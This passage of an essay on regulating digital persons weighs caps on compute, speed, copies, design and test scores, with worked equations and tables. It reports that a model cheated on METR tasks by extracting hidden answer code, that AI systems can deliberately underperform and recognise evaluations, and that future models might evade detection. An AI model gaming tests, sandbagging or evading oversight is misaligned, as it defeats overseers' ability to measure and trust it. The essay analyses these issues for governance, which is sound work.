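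The city said that overqualified officers would get bored and leave soon after expensive training. The test's manual included the same warning to employers. Its suggested score for patrol officers was 22, with a range of 20 to 28 listed as appropriate for most hiring, which is almost exactly New London's range.

Jordan produced some evidence that high scorers are no less satisfied with their jobs. The district court ruled that the city did not have to prove a connection between high scores and dissatisfaction, and the Second Circuit Court of Appeals upheld that ruling in *Jordan v. City of New London* (2000). Because Jordan had conceded that nobody has a fundamental right to be a police officer, the city needed only a rational basis for its policy, and a warning from the test's publisher was enough. The appeals court thought the policy might be unwise. The district judge said that Jordan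 "may have been disqualified unwisely but he was not denied equal protection".

The city wanted officers who would stay, but its limit selected people with middling test scores. Some of them may have been restless, and Jordan, who scored above the limit, was still working as a prison guard four years after the test. One man's career proves little about high scorers in general, but the city never had to show that its limit kept anyone in the job.

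The limit could also have favored applicants who knew about it. If Jordan had known the range in advance, he could have qualified for an interview by getting six more answers wrong. He would have been just as likely to get bored, but the city's records would have shown a suitable candidate.

A cap on digital persons would probably face a harder test in court. New London only denied Jordan a job. A law restricting how well someone may think would affect something much closer to a fundamental right, and judges might well demand the evidence that New London never had to supply.

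### A score depends on the tools

A test measures how a mind performs under particular conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that the player must learn without being told the rules or goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%, each obtained with a different harness, which is the software that connects the model to the test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations.

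If the cap were 90%, GPT-6 Astra would be legal with one harness and illegal with the other. Setting its reasoning effort to "none" would not make it legal in the second harness, where it still scored 96.7%. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at "none" and only 17.5% at "low", so it is hard to predict even whether more effort will raise or lower the score. An earlier OpenAI model shows the same sensitivity, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

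Officials could easily compare the wrong numbers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, which was measured with the standard harness.

Astra also played in a third setup where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Deciding which tools to allow a digital person is as awkward as deciding whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. A test without tools or copies would be too narrow, because a dangerous person will use both. Allowing everything they could obtain would give a better measure of the danger, but the authority would have to lend a suspect an enormous amount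 of hardware to run the test.

Scoring is another source of disagreement. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
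|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A cap of 50 hours would permit the model under the first calculation and forbid it under the other two. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work. It could be the wrong rule for a cap, because a model that breaks into a test's hidden files has shown skill at breaking into things, and counting that as failure would lower its score.

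### Doing badly on purpose

Even with a fair test, fixed tools and agreed scoring, a score shows only the minimum a person can do, because people can deliberately fail problems they could solve but can't fake solving ones they couldn't. A proof of work has the same weakness, since it shows that someone did at least a certain amount of computation but not how much more they could have done. This isn't a problem for most exams because candidates want to do well. A cap gives them a reason to do badly, since those who score low are left alone.

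Psychologists face the same problem when they assess people who may be feigning an impairment, perhaps to win compensation. One method is to show someone a series of pictures and later ask which of two pictures they saw before. A person who remembers nothing will guess and be right about half the time, while someone who is pretending may pick the wrong picture more than half the time. On 100 such questions, fewer than one guesser in 500 gets 35 or fewer right, so a score that low suggests the person knew the answers and avoided them.

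Leike and Hutter similarly observe that scoring very low on universal intelligence is as hard as scoring very high. Swapping the rewards turns an agent that reliably loses into one that reliably wins, so a very low score is also evidence of ability.

A person who wants to evade a cap can do so without extreme failure, by answering honestly up to just below the limit and then making plausible mistakes. Psychologists have other methods for detecting faked impairment, such as tests that look difficult but that people with real brain injuries usually pass. These tests work because researchers have studied how real patients perform. Nobody has comparable records for a newly designed mind, and a digital person could rehearse with copies of themselves until the performance looked natural.

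Researchers have found that AI systems can underperform too, including on chosen subjects while scoring normally on others. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol did this, but saw it reason about the evaluation environment, so a model may well know when it is being tested. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

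One way to detect an AI holding back on a test is to read its reasoning, and OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. For a digital person, this would mean reading their thoughts, which outside verification is supposed to avoid. An authority could instead test a copy from a saved state that predates the cap, because the copy would have no reason to hold back. But the copy would lack whatever the person has learned since, and the authority would be waking someone to give evidence against themselves without their knowing it.

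The people who fail such an exam by scoring too high would mostly be honest. A person planning to seize power has the strongest reason to hide their ability and is probably good at hiding it. The cap would therefore restrict honest people, while some deceptive people would pass as safe.

### Compelled answers

An exam reveals some of what is in a digital person's mind, even though the examiner never looks inside the machine. A multiple-choice test on virology shows what the person has studied. An interview about how they would attack a city reveals much more, and may make them think through a plan they had never considered.

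A sealed examiner could limit the loss of privacy. Trusted hardware would run the exam, mark it, and report only whether the total exceeded the cap, so no official would see the answers. For many practical skills, the examiner could mark the result without seeing any reasoning, for example by checking whether a program breaks into a test computer. With these precautions, an exam would reveal far less than an inspection of the person's mind, though more than a measurement of their electricity use.

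Secrecy does not ensure that candidates try their best. An exam measures ability only if the candidate is willing to show it, whereas a blood sample gives the same result whether or not the suspect cooperates. The state can force someone to answer, but it cannot tell how well they could have answered. Punishing people for scoring below their ability would require already knowing their ability. The state could edit their motives so that they always tried their best, but that would violate their minds far more seriously than the exam does.

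### Watching what people do

An authority could watch what people do in the world instead of setting exams. It might notice an attack on a bank's computers, an order for the genetic material of a dangerous virus, or a lineage quietly buying up a country's power stations. A person who can fake incompetence in an exam still has to use their real abilities to carry out a harmful plan. The evidence also automatically covers their copies and tools. METR says relevant incidents came to light because OpenAI extensively monitored its models at work inside the company.

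Monitoring need not cover everything a person does. A company that makes genetic material can screen every order without knowing anything about its customers' minds, and a power company can require two people to approve a shutdown. Such rules limit dangerous actions without limiting how capable harmless people can be.

Monitoring people's actions may reveal a threat too late. Someone who practises hacking on their own computer does nothing visible until they attack, and a society may not survive the first attack. Wider monitoring would give earlier warning, but it would have to cover private messages and computing, and would then intrude on people about as much as the inspections it was meant to replace. Monitoring also can't show that someone's capability is below a limit, because a person who has never harmed anyone may lack the capability, or may have it and be kind or waiting for an opportunity.

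### A score as a warning

A society should not cap measured performance. Such a cap aims at the right quantity, but a law can act only on the test score, which people can lower on purpose and which changes with the tools they use and how the test is marked. It is still worth testing for particular abilities. If someone shows under supervision that they can break into a well-defended power grid, officials have a good reason to ask about their plans and to protect the grid. A low score should never clear anyone of suspicion or exempt them from other limits.

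These tests will be most informative if a high score harms the candidate as little as possible. Security firms already have reasons to pay people who can find flaws in their systems, and a digital person who earns a living this way shows society a good deal about what similar minds can do. Under a cap, the same person would have a strong reason to hide that ability.

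## How caps on several quantities work together

A person can often make up for a limit on one quantity by increasing another, such as by running more copies instead of thinking faster. One equation describes much of this exchange:

C = N × s × c

- C is the computing power a lineage uses, in FLOP/s.
- N is the number of copies it runs.
- s is their subjective speed.
- c is the cost of one mind, meaning the computing power it needs to run at human speed.

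Running the reference person at human speed takes 10^18 FLOP/s. With 10^20 FLOP/s, the lineage can run one copy at 100 times human speed, 10 copies at 10 times human speed, or 100 copies at human speed.

The equation assumes that every copy has the same kind of mind and runs at the same speed. It also assumes, as Hanson does, that cost is proportional to speed, which probably understates the cost of very fast minds. It leaves out the computing power that tools use. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company that uses only a fifth of its computing power to run its automated researchers and the rest for work such as experiments. A lineage that divided its budget the same way could run only 20 reference persons at human speed.

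### One job, three arrangements

Suppose a job would take one person 100 years. Copies can share out 90 years of the work, but the other 10 years consist of steps that each depend on the one before. Extra copies shorten only the shared part, while extra speed shortens both:

time in years = (10 + 90/N) / s

The table also covers a job that copies can share out completely, and a mind that costs only 10^15 FLOP/s.

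| Cost of one mind | Copies | Speed | Job that is 90% shareable | Fully shareable job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1 | 100 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 10 | 10 | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 100 | 1 | 10.9 years | 1 year |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | 100,000 | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 100 | 1,000 | 4 days | 9 hours |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 1 | 10 years | 9 hours |

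The formula applies Amdahl's law, under which the sequential part of a job limits how much extra processors can speed it up. Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in practice were bookkeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He estimated that this bookkeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential speed.

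All six arrangements use the same computing power, so a compute cap allows either all of them or none. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, criticise AI research for a similar habit of reporting computation as a single number. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total work. More processors speed up the easy puzzles, because a solver can fill in many squares independently, but they help little with the hard one, where each square depends on the others. Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decisions are like the hard puzzle in the general case, though a parallel method may still handle most of the instances that matter or give a good enough approximation.

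Reducing the computation needed to run a mind helps a single fast copy much more than a crowd of copies running at human speed. With a thousandfold reduction, the fast copy finishes the partly sequential job in nine hours instead of a year, while the crowd still needs ten years.

A lineage can also switch between arrangements. It could run one copy at 100 times human speed for the sequential steps, then divide the same budget among 100 copies for the rest. It would finish in a year, so without a speed cap the sequential steps do little to slow it down.

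### When the formula is wrong about crowds

Real teams usually speed up less than Amdahl's law allows. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave sets of 20 programming tasks to teams of one to five identical AI agents. They assigned the tasks in advance, so the agents had little to negotiate. When 18 of the tasks were independent, teams ran about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. This was significantly below the law's limit, although the shortfall was not significant for one of the three models tested. When 16 of the tasks depended on one another, larger teams gained almost nothing. *Slow corporations* assumes heavy losses in much larger groups, guessing that increasing an AI company's researchers from 4,000 to 200,000 raises their output only about threefold.

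Copies may also repeat one another's work. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Further agents keep helping if the parameter β is positive, but there is a hard ceiling on what they can add if it is close to zero. Nobody can run this trial on emulations yet, but copies who share all their memories up to last week seem likely to reach a ceiling sooner than strangers would.

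*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at any task, except when the group draws on varied knowledge and approaches. Even then, the fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

But Amdahl's law can also understate what a crowd can do. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a bigger computer usually take on a bigger job rather than finish the same job faster. His laboratory achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 on three engineering problems using a machine with 1,024 processors, because the parallel part of each problem grew with the machine while the sequential part did not. By his formula, 100 copies who spend a tenth of their year on sequential work and the rest on parallel work complete 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 person-years of work in that year.

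The version that applies depends on the danger. Breaking into one particular bank is a job of fixed size, and a crowd may be little better at it than one person. But someone willing to rob any of 10,000 banks can give each new copy a different target.

### What each cap leaves free

The next table gives the answers to the two questions when one quantity is capped at a time. Times are for the 100-year job that is 90% shareable, unless otherwise noted.

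| Cap | What remains free | Does it hold down dangerous capability? | Can an outsider check it without reading thoughts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power: 10^20 FLOP/s per lineage | The balance between copies and speed, and the cost of a mind. A mind that costs a thousandth as much finishes in 9 hours. | Only among minds of similar cost | Yes, in known data centres |
| Subjective speed: 10 | Copies and design. The job takes at least a year, but a fully shareable one has no minimum. | Partly, for emulations | Yes for emulations on trusted hardware; there is no clear unit for designed minds |
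| Memory: 350 terabytes per copy | Speed, copies, and recomputing what the person cannot store | Hardly at all | Storage on a known device, yes; working memory, no |
| Copies: 10 per lineage | Speed and design. One copy at a million times human speed finishes in under an hour. | Partly, for emulations | On registered machines, with records of descent |
| Design: no unlisted edits | Speed and copies | Partly, for emulations | Yes for emulations on trusted hardware |
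| Measured performance: a maximum score | Everything, for someone who fails on purpose | Not against a deceptive person | An exam shows only the least a person can do |

A ban on edits does more when combined with a compute cap than it does alone. If an authority approves the simulator and bans changes to the mind, it knows c, the compute needed to run one person. A compute cap then limits the number of copies multiplied by their speed, which it cannot do if engineers are free to reduce the compute each mind needs.

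### Per person or per lineage

A law could give each running person a computing budget or make a whole lineage share one. If every person may use 10^18 FLOP/s, 100 copies of the reference person may legally use 10^20 FLOP/s between them. A limit per person therefore doesn't cap the total computation that copies can use. A shared budget does, because each new copy leaves less for the others. Speed is a property of a single running mind, so a cap per person is the natural choice for it.

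To enforce a shared budget, an authority has to know who shares it, because copies could otherwise register as unrelated people. Trusted hardware could keep the necessary records without reading the contents of anyone's mind. Whenever a simulator started a copy, it would sign an entry linking the copy's new identity to a fingerprint of the saved state. Following these entries back would identify the founder of the lineage. The records would still reveal when people copied themselves and who their relatives were, so the authority should see only the lineage's total unless it had grounds to look further.

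Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose similar accounting for AI. A model's total would count all the computation that could have affected its output, including the training of earlier models. A fine-tuned model would inherit the original's total, and a small model trained on a larger one's output would inherit the larger one's total. The same rule could cover a digital person who trains a new mind to imitate them instead of copying themselves.

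Two details would need to change for digital persons. First, the accounting stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input. In a society where digital persons teach one another and read one another's books, it might never stop, and everybody would belong to one lineage. The rule should probably cover copying and deliberate imitation but not ordinary teaching. Second, the *Appendixes* leave out trial models that developers discard on the basis of human judgement. If a lineage tested 10,000 altered copies and deleted all but the best, this exemption would leave out nearly all the computation behind the improvement. A lineage's budget must count every copy while it runs, even if it is later deleted.

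A shared budget can be unfair to relatives. If it allows 100 persons at human speed and the lineage has 200 members, they can each run at only half speed. Someone who split off 50 years ago could be slowed down because a relative they have never met keeps making copies. The law could guarantee each established member a minimum share and let new copies run only on what is left.

### Three packages

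Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, proposes hard limits for AI of 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s while a system runs. The chips would help enforce the limits. Each could connect only to chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster, and could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. Overseers would see usage figures but not the data or the models. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may force regulators to lower the limits or make computing power largely irrelevant.

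The rate limit happens to match the budget in the worked example. The limit on the total would stop the reference person after 32 years of ordinary life, so only the rate limit is suitable for people. All the packages below use 10^20 FLOP/s per lineage.

If the law caps speed at 10 times human speed as well as capping compute, the reference person's lineage does best with 10 copies at that speed, and finishes the partly sequential job in 1.9 years. A lineage whose minds need 10^15 FLOP/s can run 10,000 copies at the same speed. It still needs a year for the partly sequential job, but it finishes the fully shareable one in nine hours. The main remaining danger is therefore a large crowd of efficient minds, along with minds improved by redesign. Designed minds face only the compute cap, because nobody can define their subjective speed.

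The package of caps also harms some people who threaten nobody. An emulation who needs 10^22 FLOP/s to run at human speed could run at only a hundredth of that speed, and someone who wanted a robot body only a few centimetres tall would be too slow to control it well. To check compliance, outsiders would need a list of the chips, a power meter, signed reports of the simulator's steps, and records of descent, none of which requires reading anyone's thoughts.

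**Compute per lineage with proof of an unedited mind.** This package drops the speed cap and requires everyone to run on an approved simulator without unlisted edits. For the reference person's lineage, the number of copies multiplied by their speed can then never exceed 100. The fully shareable job takes a year again, because nobody can run their mind on a thousandth of the compute. However, one copy may run at 100 times human speed, which gives it almost two years to prepare during a week's debate in parliament. The package also doesn't limit the talents of a brilliant and malicious human mind, and designed minds need separate rules because proof that they are unedited means little.

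The harmless people who lose most are those who want edits that the authority has not listed. Large lineages also lose out, as do people whose emulations need a lot of computation. The authority could help this last group by stating the budget in persons instead of FLOP/s. A lineage could then run 100 persons at human speed, or the equivalent, however much computation its approved simulator needs. If the lineage switched to a new simulator that needed a thousandth of the computation, its FLOP/s allowance would fall to a thousandth as well.

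Checking this package requires records of descent, an inventory of chips, and trusted hardware that signs every step. That hardware already counts the simulator's steps, so a speed cap would require no further access. A speed cap of 10 would cut the fast copy's time to prepare to a tenth. That is a large gain in safety for a small loss of freedom, so a society that adopts the ban on edits should also adopt the speed cap.

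Adding a cap of 10 copies, a limit on memory and a maximum exam score brings the total to six caps. If one copy needs 10^18 FLOP/s to run at human speed, ten copies at 10 times that speed need 10^20 FLOP/s, which is exactly the compute cap. The compute cap therefore no longer restricts thinking, though it still limits how much computing the lineage can use for tools. The authority can also use it to check the lineage's other reports. If a lineage reports ten copies at 10 times human speed but its hardware is doing three times as much computing as they need, the authority should ask what else is running.

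The partly sequential job still takes 1.9 years, so the memory and performance caps add no delay. They mainly burden people who keep large archives and people who answer exams honestly. Enforcing the performance cap also requires the most intrusive access, since it may involve reading people's reasoning.

Some dangers remain even with all six caps. A lineage could use hidden computers, and a designed mind could be far more capable than its computing power suggests. Separate lineages could also join forces: ten lineages that each keep to a limit of ten copies could together run 100 people at 10 times human speed. Different lineages would lack the complete trust that copies have in one another, so the police could use informers and offers of leniency, as they do with human conspiracies.

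### Limiting how fast a quantity rises

A law could instead limit how quickly a quantity increases, without setting a final level. In a post on the governance of superintelligence, OpenAI suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a later call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would scale up slowly instead of racing in secret. They would disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check. A digital person who made the same disclosure might keep their synapses private but expose their running thoughts.

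Limiting growth is useful when nobody knows which level is dangerous, because it would give society time to improve its defences without making anyone give up what they already had. But the delay is finite. A lineage that starts with the equivalent of 100 persons at human speed would reach a million in about 13 years if it may double every year, or in about 41 years if it may grow by 25% a year.

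The limit also has to apply to the right quantity. If computing power may rise by 25% a year while the cost of running a mind halves every year, the number of copies multiplied by their speed grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the lineage reaches a million in ten years. Limiting persons' worth of thinking instead avoids this for emulations. OpenAI's suggestion applies to capability itself, which an authority would have to measure with tests that people can fail on purpose.

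A percentage limit also favours lineages that are already large. A lineage that expected such a law could start thousands of idle copies beforehand to secure a high starting point. Someone who started alone and grew by 25% a year would need more than 20 years to reach 100 persons, and by then every older lineage could have grown by the same factor.

A better rule would set one ceiling for every lineage and raise it in steps. The ceiling might start at 100 persons and rise only after the authority had checked that courts, police and computer defences could cope with the next level. OpenAI has since called for shared safety bars that determine when AI development should slow or stop, and officials could use similar tests to decide when to hold the ceiling where it is. Holding it is much easier than lowering it, which would make people slow down or pause copies who are already alive.
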